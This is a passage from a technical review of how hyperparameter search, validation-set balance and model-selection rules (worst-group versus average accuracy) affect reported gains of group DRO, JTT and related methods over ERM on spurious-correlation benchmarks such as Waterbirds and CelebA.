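Liu and colleagues reused those three pairs of penalty and learning rate in 2021, when they compared JTT with ERM, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure (LfF). Neither CVaR DRO nor LfF uses group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest loss. LfF trains two networks side by side and uses the first one's losses to decide which examples count more in training the second.

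ERM tuned only the three pairs. For the other methods, Liu and colleagues combined each pair with settings specific to the method. On Waterbirds, they tried three values of CVaR DRO's fraction and five of LfF's loss parameter. For JTT, they tried three lengths for the first training run and several values for how many times to repeat the misclassified examples. Those values were probably 20, 50 and 100 for images, based on the grid Idrissi and colleagues later used, which would give JTT 27 configurations. On the text datasets, JTT could also use a different optimizer in each of its two training runs.

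Liu and colleagues copied group DRO's Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI scores from the 2019 paper, which used group adjustments. They trained group DRO themselves only on CivilComments, without adjustments.

| Method | Configurations on Waterbirds | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3 | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 9 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 15 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 27, if the upweighting grid had three values | 86.7 | 81.1 |
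| Group DRO (copied) | 8 | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Among the four methods that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, those tried with more configurations had higher worst-group accuracy. The extra search could explain this pattern, but so could the methods with more hyperparameters being better. With a standard deviation of 3 points, running 27 trials instead of three would add about 3.5 points, far less than JTT's 14.1-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds.

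The ERM baseline also changed, rising from 63.7% to 72.6% on Waterbirds even though Liu and colleagues used the code that Sagawa and colleagues had released and tried the same three pairs. This cut group DRO's apparent lead from 27.7 points to 18.8 without a new group DRO run. The only change to ERM's Waterbirds setup that Liu and colleagues mention is a batch size of 64 instead of 128, chosen for computational convenience. On CelebA they kept the batch size at 128, and ERM's accuracy barely changed (from 47.8% to 47.2%).

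### Fifty configurations for every method

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of each method on each dataset. They independently drew the learning rate from three values between 0.00001 and 0.001 and the penalty from five values between 0.0001 and 1. Batch sizes ranged from 2 to 128 for images and from 2 to 32 for text. They ran every configuration five times with different random initializations and data orders, then chose the configuration and epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. Without group labels in the validation set, every method's average falls by at least 10 points.

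The next table sets their results beside those from 2019. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Dataset | ERM, 2019 | ERM, 50 trials | Group DRO, 2019 | Group DRO, 50 trials | Lead, 2019 | Lead, 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 91.4 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 41.1 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 77.7 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
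| CivilComments | – | 61.3 ± 2.0 | – | 69.9 ± 1.2 | – | 8.6 |

Nearly all of the lead on Waterbirds and most of the lead on CelebA disappeared. With five runs per method, the remaining 1.6-point lead on Waterbirds is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be noise. The remaining 7.2-point lead on CelebA is about four standard errors.

Most of the change came from ERM, which gained 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 31.9 on CelebA. Group DRO lost 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. Its loss on Waterbirds may have to do with the group adjustment, which Idrissi and colleagues do not list among their hyperparameters. Chance may also have contributed, because group DRO's accuracy varied a lot between runs. Sagawa and colleagues reported the sampling error of the test set (1.1 points for group DRO on Waterbirds) but not the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to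 know how typical their 91.4% was.

JTT's average advantage over ERM across the four datasets shrank even more, from 16.2 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments to 0.6 when each method had 50 trials. The two methods were then within 0.1 points of each other on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while ERM was ahead by 4.1 on CelebA and JTT was ahead by 6.5 on CivilComments.

An equal number of trials still favored some methods. ERM has 105 possible configurations on the image datasets, so 50 trials can cover almost half of them. JTT has 1,890 on Waterbirds because it has two extra hyperparameters, so 50 trials cover less than 3%. JTT also takes about twice as long per epoch (74 minutes, compared with 39 for ERM). *Show Your Work with Confidence* recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute each one uses when models differ in size, and by that measure JTT was given more compute.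 ERM and group DRO have the same 105 configurations and take the same 39 minutes per epoch, so the comparison between them is fairer than the one between ERM and JTT.

ERM may also benefit more from a long search than group DRO does. Idrissi and colleagues list the range of test accuracies among each method's five best trials, ranked on validation data:

| Dataset | ERM, five best trials | Group DRO, five best trials |
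|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 to 85.6 | 86.4 to 88.2 |
| CelebA | 75.4 to 80.8 | 86.7 to 87.4 |
| MultiNLI | 65.6 to 67.6 | 76.4 to 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 60.4 to 61.3 | 68.0 to 69.9 |

On the image datasets, ERM's range is at least three times as wide. The normal model shows why this matters even when both methods get k trials. Writing D for group DRO and E for ERM, the expected lead is

$$(\mu_D-\mu_E)+(\sigma_D-\sigma_E)\,e_k$$

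If ERM's scores vary more (σ_E > σ_D), the second term is negative and grows in magnitude with k, so group DRO's lead shrinks as both methods try more settings. Letting both methods try only a few settings would then make group DRO look better than letting both try many. This would apply only to the image datasets, because on the text datasets the two ranges are similar or group DRO's is wider. The top five trials are also weak evidence for the spread of all fifty.

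### What else changed besides the number of trials

The three papers' searches differed in more than the number of trials, so the increase from three trials to fifty may not fully explain ERM's improvement.

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM configurations per image dataset | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| Learning rate and penalty | Fixed pairs | Same fixed pairs | Drawn independently |
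| Batch size on Waterbirds | 128 | 64 | 2 to 128 |
| Batch size on CelebA | 128 | 128 | 2 to 128 |
| ERM worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.6 | 85.5 |
| ERM worst-group accuracy, CelebA | 47.8 | 47.2 | 79.7 |

The first 8.9 points of ERM's gain on Waterbirds came with no more configurations tried than before. The smaller batch size is a plausible cause, because ERM's accuracy changed on Waterbirds, where the batch size changed, but not on CelebA, where the batch size stayed the same. Different random seeds could also have contributed.

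Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM configuration on Waterbirds had a batch size of 4, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.001, and it performed best at about epoch 257. Batches that small make each gradient estimate noisier, and 257 epochs amount to roughly 308,000 updates, compared with about 11,000 for the full 300 epochs at a batch size of 128. The five best ERM trials had an average batch size of 4, so the small batch size was not peculiar to the best one. Sagawa and colleagues could have tried many more penalties at a batch size of 128 without testing anything close to this configuration.

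On CelebA, the best ERM configuration was much closer to the original grid, with a batch size of 128, a penalty of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues had tried that penalty and learning rate, but never together. They might have found this configuration with one more trial. They might also have rejected it, because they kept only learning rates at which training was stable, and its accuracy varied considerably between runs (±3.7 points). The five best ERM trials all combined the 0.1 penalty with a learning rate of at least 0.0001.

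In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large learning rates make models rely less on misleading correlations across several other datasets, architectures and optimizers. This fits the CelebA result but does not explain the Waterbirds result, because the original Waterbirds grid already included a learning rate ten times higher than the winning one.

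The published range of the five best trials allows a rough check on how much the number of trials matters within the wider search. If a researcher had drawn only three of the 50 ERM trials on Waterbirds at random, the chance of including at least one of the five best would have been

$$1-\binom{45}{3}\Big/\binom{50}{3}\approx 0.28$$

The number of trials matters. A three-trial search would usually have missed the top five settings, while a ten-trial search would have had a 69% chance of including at least one. But more than a quarter of three-trial searches would have reached at least 79.4% test accuracy, the lowest among those five and well above both earlier ERM results, with no more trials than ERM had in 2019. The three papers don't vary ERM's batch size, learning rate, penalty and number of runs one at a time, so their results can't show how many of the 21.8 points come from each.

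### Why the gap on MultiNLI remained

ERM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI hardly depended on the hyperparameter search. It was 66.4% with one configuration in 2019, 67.9% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 67.6% with 50 random configurations. Group DRO reached 78.0% with 50 random configurations, 8.4 points ahead of the next best method, group reweighting. Of the results on the three datasets in the original comparison, those on MultiNLI are therefore the best evidence that the group DRO objective itself raises worst-group accuracy.

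Idrissi and colleagues attribute this to how seldom the shortcut helps, which forces a classifier to also learn other features. Balancing the groups completely removes the correlation between negation and contradiction, which they consider too strong a correction for a mild problem. Group subsampling, for example, leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, and a short run with group reweighting has a similar effect. Group DRO instead adjusts its weights to the current losses, so it can give a group extra weight without making all groups count equally.

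The explanation is a conjecture and is presented as one. The example given for it is one hand-picked sentence pair, in which group DRO's prediction depended on the word "remembering" and two balancing methods got the answer wrong. The explanation accounts better for group DRO's lead over balancing than for its lead over ERM, which discards no data. But the 2019 results fit the explanation reasonably well, because group reweighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI and much better than ERM on both image datasets.

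The gap may also depend on model size. *Importance Tempering* (2022) reports worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI of 74.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO with BERT Large, a bigger version of the network used in the other experiments. Group DRO's lead is 2.9 points here, compared with 10 to 11 in those experiments, almost entirely because ERM does better. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the larger lead is partly due to the smaller model.

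### A smaller search over a better range

Research on domain generalization, where a model trains on several sources of data and is tested on a new one, more directly compares the effect of the range of settings searched with the effect of the number tried. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed benchmark gives every algorithm the same number of random trials, about 4,142 training runs each. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) lacked the compute for that many runs, so they redesigned the search.

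| Hyperparameter | DomainBed | Redesigned search |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (per domain) | Random, 8 to 45 | 32 |
| Learning rate | Random, 0.00001 to 0.0003 | 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.00005 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Weight penalty | Random, 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.000001 or 0.0001 |
| Runs per algorithm | About 4,142 | 396 |

The new grid has 18 configurations, each run once for each of the 22 held-out domains across the five datasets, for a total of 396 runs. With less than a tenth of the original runs, ERM's average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 63.3% to 64.2%. Cha and colleagues present this as proof that their search needs less computation and is more effective.

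That overstates the improvement, because they also tripled the length of training on DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets. ERM's accuracy there went from 40.9% to 44.0%, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise in the average. On the other four datasets the results were mixed:

| Dataset | ERM, DomainBed search | ERM, redesigned search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | −1.3 |
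| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | −0.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | +1.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | +1.7 |

The average over these four rose by only 0.3 points, but the number of runs was cut tenfold, which would normally lower the expected best score. A narrower and better-placed range made up for the loss. However, the result applies only loosely to worst-group accuracy, because the scores are average accuracy on a new domain and the search also changed how the hyperparameters carried over between data splits.

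A fair comparison with group DRO has to state the range of each method's hyperparameter search as well as the number of trials, and later papers differ in how far they equalize either. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses one set of ERM hyperparameters for all the image datasets, apart from batch size, and does not tune them for worst-group accuracy. For group DRO, it searches a grid over the group adjustment, the penalty and the learning rate. It uses worst-group validation accuracy for early stopping with both methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses random search over all of each method's hyperparameters and selects every method's model by worst-group accuracy. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes manually tuning the learning rate, batch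 size and penalty for every method, with a comparable number of configurations each but only one random seed.

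## What is lost when models are selected by average accuracy

All the searches compared so far, wide or narrow, ended with researchers checking worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data. Without group labels they can't do that, and the obvious substitute is to keep the model with the highest average validation accuracy. Write W(M, S) for the worst-group test accuracy of method M when score S selects its model. The cost of the substitution is then

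$$C_M = W(M, S_{\text{group}}) - W(M, S_{\text{avg}})$$

Liu and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy drops when models are selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, testing three methods on two datasets. Idrissi and colleagues measured the same drop for seven methods, averaged over four datasets. Every drop they report is at least 10 points.

### Methods that train without group labels

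The first experiment compared JTT, Learning from Failure (LfF) and CVaR DRO. LfF uses one network's losses to weight examples for a second. CVaR DRO trains on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, and the average loss on that fraction is an upper bound on the average loss of any group at least that large. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each way of tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Cost | CelebA, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | Cost |
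|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 24.2 | 81.1 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 44.1 | 33.9 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 13.9 | 64.4 | 36.1 | 28.3 |

Selecting models by average accuracy changes the ranking of methods as well as their worst-group accuracy. JTT's lead over CVaR DRO on Waterbirds shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.5, and LfF drops from second place to last on both datasets.

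*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which proposes a less pessimistic variant of CVaR DRO, repeated the test. When tuned by average accuracy, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 62.7% on Waterbirds and 42.1% on CelebA, CVaR DRO 63.9% and 33.6%, and LfF 48.6% and 34.0%. Only LfF on CelebA differed much from the earlier results. The baselines used the code that Liu and colleagues had released, so the agreement is better evidence that the results are not due to chance than that they don't depend on the implementation. One of the two versions of the paper's own method did better than the baselines, with 69.3% and 52.4%, but scored 17.0 and 28.5 points lower than when it was tuned with group labels.

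Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker ℓ2 penalties and more epochs, as one would expect, since rare groups count little toward the average. On CelebA, the JTT model they chose by worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM.

Group information can also influence which hyperparameters are tried before a model is selected. For CVaR DRO on CelebA, Liu and colleagues added α = 0.00852, the smallest group's share of the training data, to their usual three values. This value was chosen when they selected models using group labels. A researcher without group labels would have had no particular reason to try it, so even the average-tuned score of 36.1% comes from a grid designed partly with group information.

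The comparison has no row for ERM. The same paper's ERM models reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, higher than any of the average-tuned scores in the table, but they were tuned with group-labeled validation data and the methods in the table were not. Determining whether group labels favor the specialized methods or raise every method's score requires knowing how far ERM's scores also fall without those labels.

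### The same change for seven methods

Idrissi and colleagues kept their search of 50 configurations per method, including ERM and group DRO, and changed only the selection score, from worst-group to average validation accuracy. They also tested class reweighting and class subsampling, which work like the group versions but balance classes instead of groups, so they need no group labels in training.

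The paper reports the first and third columns of numbers below, averaged over the four datasets. The rest follows by subtraction.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Cost | Lead over ERM, by worst group | Lead over ERM, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 | – | – |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 | 0.6 | −3.5 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
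| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 | −3.9 | −12.7 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 |

ERM loses about as much worst-group accuracy as group DRO. Group subsampling loses the least and ends up above group DRO, as one might expect given that its worst-group accuracy stays fairly steady during training. Class reweighting, which uses no group labels when models are selected by average accuracy, is 2.5 points below group DRO and 1.9 points above group reweighting.

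ERM selected with group labels reached 73.5%, which also beats all three methods that had group labels in training but not in selection. The best of those, group subsampling, reached 68.4%. This is the strongest support for the paper's conclusion that group labels matter most for model selection.

In practice, few people would select group DRO by average accuracy, because anyone who has labeled a whole training set by group can set part of it aside for validation. The 65.6% score mainly helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of model selection.

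### Splitting the gap between group DRO and ERM

Suppose a paper compares group DRO, selected with group labels, with an ERM model selected by average accuracy. On these averages the gap would be 80.5 − 57.9 = 22.6 points. One way to split it is to give ERM the validation labels first and then change the objective:

$$22.6=\underbrace{(73.5-57.9)}_{\text{selection: }15.6}+\underbrace{(80.5-73.5)}_{\text{objective: }7.0}$$

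The other is to change the objective first and then add the validation labels:

$$22.6=\underbrace{(65.6-57.9)}_{\text{objective: }7.7}+\underbrace{(80.5-65.6)}_{\text{selection: }14.9}$$

In either order, the objective accounts for about a third of the gap and selection for about two thirds. The two answers are close because ERM and group DRO have similar selection costs. For any method M,

$$\text{lead}_{\text{avg}}(M)=\text{lead}_{\text{group}}(M)+C_{\text{ERM}}-C_M$$

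and for group DRO the last two terms differ by only 0.7 points. Group labels at selection therefore raise both methods and leave the gap between them nearly unchanged. The apparent advantage grows from about 7 points to 22.6 only when group DRO has the labels and ERM does not.

When selected with group labels, JTT has worst-group accuracy 16.2 points higher than ERM selected by average accuracy, but at most 0.6 of those points come from the method. Switching from ERM to JTT while still selecting by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points, and using group labels for validation then adds 19.7.

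For group subsampling, the order matters more. Its gap of 20.9 points splits into 5.3 for the training method and 15.6 for selection, or into 10.5 and 10.4 in the other order. A statement such as "selection explains two thirds of the gain" therefore applies only to group DRO in this experiment.

The original group DRO comparison did not have this mismatch, since Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels to choose ERM's stopping point. But readers can easily create it by accident when they compare rows in a published table. For example, the main results table in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) lists JTT and several other methods, including the paper's own, under a heading for methods that do not require group labels, with crosses for both training and validation labels. According to the caption, the marks refer to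 labels used for training. But according to the text, these methods used worst-group validation accuracy for early stopping, and most also used it for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* states more clearly that even methods designed to work without group labels rely on them to choose the final checkpoint.

### What a narrow search does to the split

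Group labels can raise ERM's score only if the search has produced an ERM model that does well on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' regularization experiments did not produce one. Their results at the default setting, with a strong penalty, and with early stopping can roughly substitute for the missing ERM row. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy when one of those settings is selected by worst-group accuracy or by average accuracy, using the published test scores for both.

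| Dataset | ERM, by worst group | ERM, by average | Group DRO, by worst group | Group DRO, by average | Lead, by worst group | Lead, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 26.0 | 16.9 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 37.8 | 88.3 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 3.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 66.0 | 77.7 | 66.4 | 11.7 | 0.4 |

Here, selecting models by average accuracy lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy by at most 3.3 points and group DRO's by 9.1, 47.2 and 11.3. Most of group DRO's lead disappears, even though neither method has an advantage in label access. This is nearly the opposite of what Idrissi and colleagues found.

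The two results are compatible. In the smaller experiment, all of ERM's settings performed poorly on the image datasets, so it hardly mattered which one a researcher picked. The search of 50 configurations included much better ERM models, which were identified using group labels. Validation group labels help a method more when its candidate models differ more in worst-group accuracy, and a wider search gives ERM a more varied set of candidates.

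On CelebA, the gap between group DRO selected by worst-group accuracy and ERM selected by average accuracy is 50.5 points. How much of that gap is credited to the objective and how much to selection depends on which is changed first. The first change accounts for 3.3 points and the second for 47.2. In this small set of models, group DRO needs suitable regularization to help, and selecting by average accuracy doesn't pick the suitably regularized model, so nearly all the gain depends on having both the objective and the group labels.

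This reconstruction has only two or three candidates per method and uses test scores where a real selection would use validation scores. It is enough to show that selecting by average accuracy does not always lower worst-group accuracy by nearly the same amount for ERM and group DRO, but not to estimate either drop precisely.

### Stopping time and hyperparameters

Changing the selection score can change both the configuration and the epoch that are chosen. Liu and colleagues do not report the two effects separately. Han and Zou's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of epoch choice.

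Han and Zou's method, GIC, infers group labels for the training data. It trains a small classifier to predict the attribute by looking for a feature that correlates strongly with the class in the training set but differently in a second dataset with other group proportions. The second dataset doesn't need class labels. GIC then passes the inferred groups to an existing training method. Han and Zou tried four: group DRO, subsampling the inferred groups, upsampling as in JTT, and Mixup, which blends pairs of examples that share a class but not an attribute, or an attribute but not a class.

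The hyperparameters for this last stage came from earlier papers, and true group labels on the validation set were used only to decide when to stop training. The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with this early stopping.

| Final training method | Second dataset | Waterbirds, without | Waterbirds, with | CelebA, without | CelebA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Labeled | 77.1 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 82.1 |
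| Group DRO | Unlabeled | 70.1 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Subsampling | Labeled | 80.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| Subsampling | Unlabeled | 79.6 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 83.1 |
| Upsampling | Labeled | 77.7 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 87.2 |
| Upsampling | Unlabeled | 70.9 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Mixup | Labeled | 80.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 89.4 |
| Mixup | Unlabeled | 80.5 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 89.5 |

Early stopping with group labels helped in all 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 11.2 points. The average gain was 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CelebA. Group DRO gained the most on average (6.4 points) and subsampling the least (3.4). Subsampling's smaller gain again fits the finding that it depends less on when training stops. With Mixup, the gains on CivilComments were 4.9 and 5.7 points.

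These gains are much smaller than the 13.9 to 52.8 points in the experiment on JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO, which suggests that the stopping point accounts for a modest part of the total loss and the configuration for more of it. But the two experiments use different methods and different baselines. Han and Zou compare stopping based on group labels with no early stopping, rather than with stopping at the best average accuracy. Their runs without early stopping also benefit indirectly from group labels, because the hyperparameters came from JTT and other papers, where they had been tuned for worst-group accuracy. A researcher with no group-labeled data and no earlier papers on the same benchmark would probably lose more.

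The regularization test by Idrissi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It allowed only the weakest penalty and no early stopping, and all seven methods lost less under these restrictions than when models were selected by average accuracy. Group DRO lost 10.3 points instead of 14.9, and group subsampling lost 1.5 instead of 10.4.

If selecting by average accuracy only led to weak penalties and long training, the two losses should have been about equal, so the extra loss must come from other choices. The learning rate and batch size are likely sources, because group labels still guided the choice of both in the regularization test, and Idrissi and colleagues found that the methods were most sensitive to the learning rate. Selecting by average accuracy could also favor a strong penalty that suits the common groups, as it does for ERM on CelebA in the 2019 results.

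### Noise, averages and the choice of rule

Idrissi and colleagues give no error bars for the drops in accuracy, but the spreads they report for group-label selection allow a rough estimate. If the datasets are independent, group DRO's average lead of 7.0 points over ERM has a standard error of about 0.7. The spreads under average selection are probably no smaller, so the change in that lead from 7.0 to 7.7 could easily be chance. JTT's lead of 0.6 points has a standard error of about 1.0, so it is indistinguishable from zero. JTT's fall from 0.6 to −3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is nearly three standard errors if the spreads are similar. These estimates don't include the chance involved in picking one configuration from 50.

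The averages may also hide large differences between datasets. A lead that shrank by 10 points on CelebA and grew by 10 on MultiNLI would leave the average unchanged. JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO each lost 14 to 19 points more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, so the loss does vary by dataset. Idrissi and colleagues do not break down their own losses by dataset. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs for the experiment with JTT, LfF and CVaR DRO, but seeds alone are unlikely to explain losses as large as 14 to 53 points.

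Later papers sometimes merge the two sets of results. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) describes them as a drop of 10% to 25%. This range matches the seven-method averages but understates the individual results, since five of the six are above 24 points, counting JTT's 24.2 on Waterbirds.

A more recent experiment suggests that selection can affect conclusions about training data as well as methods. *GRIT* (2025) trains on pairs of examples meant to differ only in features irrelevant to the class, such as the background. With worst-group validation, an equal mix of two types of pairs reached 71.9% worst-group accuracy, 15.2 points more than the better of the two types alone. With a validation score weighted toward the training distribution, the mix reached 51.7% and led by only 2.4 points. Someone using the second score might reasonably have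 concluded that mixing the pairs wasn't worth the effort.

These losses all come from selecting models by average accuracy, which is a weak label-free rule. When Li and colleagues selected JTT models by how similar their accuracies were across classes, JTT lost 3.3 points on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds. Han and Zou's stopping results don't test such a rule. Yang and colleagues also found that selecting by worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective. The 15.6 points that ERM lost are therefore specific to selection by average accuracy, and a better rule could recover some of them without group labels.

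Selecting models with group labels is less reliable when data are scarce. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss in multi-group learning, a related setting where one predictor must do well on many, possibly overlapping, groups. Tuning by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group with 26,000 training points per run, but it was unreliable with 260 and sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss, because an estimate based on a few examples from one group is very noisy.

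## How many validation labels are needed, and how the validation set is balanced

Group-label selection relies on an estimate of accuracy for the rarest group, and the quality of that estimate is limited by how many validation examples the group has. On Waterbirds, the rarest group has many more validation examples than a random split would give it, because Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set differently from the training set. Results on Waterbirds therefore reflect better conditions for group-label selection than a practitioner with so few images would normally have.

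### The Waterbirds validation set

Sagawa and colleagues set aside 20% of the official training photographs for validation and split each bird type in that set evenly between the two backgrounds, compared with 95 to 5 in the training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the resulting counts, from which the shares can be calculated.

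| Group | Training images | Share | Validation images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 11.1% |

The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set but has more than twice as many waterbirds on land. It is group-balanced in the sense that rare groups are more common in it than in the training data. The classes are still uneven, with 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird.

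Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set to get stable hyperparameters for comparing training methods. They could do this only because they made the images themselves. They stress that a practitioner would normally split the available data at random, and they expect tuning by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier on a skewed validation set.

The group DRO experiments on MultiNLI used an enlarged validation set. The standard release puts about 90% of the sentence pairs in the training set and 5% in a public development set, and keeps the last 5% behind an online leaderboard that doesn't report accuracy by group. For the experiments, the public pairs were pooled and divided 50-20-30 into training, validation and test sets. The new validation set has 613 entailments with a negation word, where the original development set would have had about 160, but the training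 set lost nearly half its pairs. The CelebA experiments used the official split, in which blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and the validation images.

### Average accuracy on a balanced set

The two groups with mismatched backgrounds make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set and half of the validation set. They therefore account for half the weight in plain validation accuracy, even when no background labels are used.

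The earlier hypothetical training run, with its 95% majority and 5% minority, shows how much the balance of the validation set can matter. Selecting by average accuracy weighted by those shares led to epoch 100, where minority accuracy was 60%. With equal weights, the averages at epochs 1, 20 and 100 are 86.0%, 86.5% and 79.5%, which leads to epoch 20, where minority accuracy is 78%. Any minority weight between 18% and 54% gives the same choice. Selecting by plain accuracy on a balanced set doesn't use group labels directly, but someone had to know the backgrounds to build the set. Liu and colleagues likewise count a group-balanced validation set as a form of group information.

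Whether this balancing affected the published losses from selecting models by average accuracy depends on how researchers computed the average. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracy by each group's share of the training data, which removes the effect of the balancing. Liu and colleagues' ERM results are consistent with the same weighting. Their model correctly classified 72.6% of waterbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 99.3% of landbirds on land. Weighting these figures by the training shares gives 97.3%, the average they report, whereas weighting by the test shares would give about 86%.

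Liu and colleagues report tuning by average validation accuracy but don't give the group weights. They built on the code that Sagawa and colleagues released, so they probably also weighted each group by its share of the training data. If so, their experiment approximates tuning on a skewed validation set without group labels, but with less noise than such a set would produce. The reweighting also requires group labels.

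Idrissi and colleagues report seven-method averages that combine four datasets, without showing the weighting. If they selected models by plain accuracy, they still used group information indirectly on Waterbirds, and the 15.6 points that ERM lost probably understate the loss with a randomly drawn validation set.

The balanced images also help as training data. LaBonte and colleagues added half of each validation set to ERM's training data, without using group labels in the loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.4% to 81.6%, but on CelebA, whose validation set is as skewed as its training set, it rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%. The added images enlarged the Waterbirds training set by about an eighth and more than doubled its number of waterbirds on land.

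### The error in a rare group's accuracy

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, and the validation set has n_g independent examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}$$

The table applies this to the smallest validation group in each dataset, assuming 85% accuracy throughout. The second row is hypothetical and shows Waterbirds with a validation set of the same size but with the training set's group proportions.

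| Validation set | Total examples | Smallest group | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 3.1 |
| Waterbirds, if skewed like the training set | 1,199 | 14 | 9.5 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 613 | 1.4 |
| CivilComments, four coarse groups | 45,180 | 2,111 | 0.8 |

CelebA has over 16 times as many validation images as Waterbirds, but accuracy on its rarest group can be measured only slightly more precisely. A Waterbirds validation set with the training set's group proportions would need about 11,400 images to contain 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the size of the whole training set. If the group had only 14 examples, each image would change its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so a single wrong annotation could change which model scores highest. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain some incorrect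 labels.

Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat easier, because both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on a fraction d of the group, and that their true accuracies differ by Δ. The standard error of the measured difference is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n_g}}$$

A small labeled set can rule out a very bad model but can't rank several good ones. The number of rare examples needed to compare two models depends on the difference in their accuracy and on d, the share of rare examples that exactly one of them classifies correctly. When the difference is 24 points and d = 0.30, about 17 rare examples make the difference twice its standard error. When the difference is 3 points and d = 0.10, it takes about 440.

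Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downward when groups have similar true accuracies, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 85% on both waterbird groups, the lower of the two accuracies measured on the actual validation set will average about 83.3%. A model with one clearly worst group doesn't have this bias, so selecting models with group labels slightly disfavors models with even accuracy across groups, the kind group DRO aims to produce.

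### Picking the best of many noisy scores

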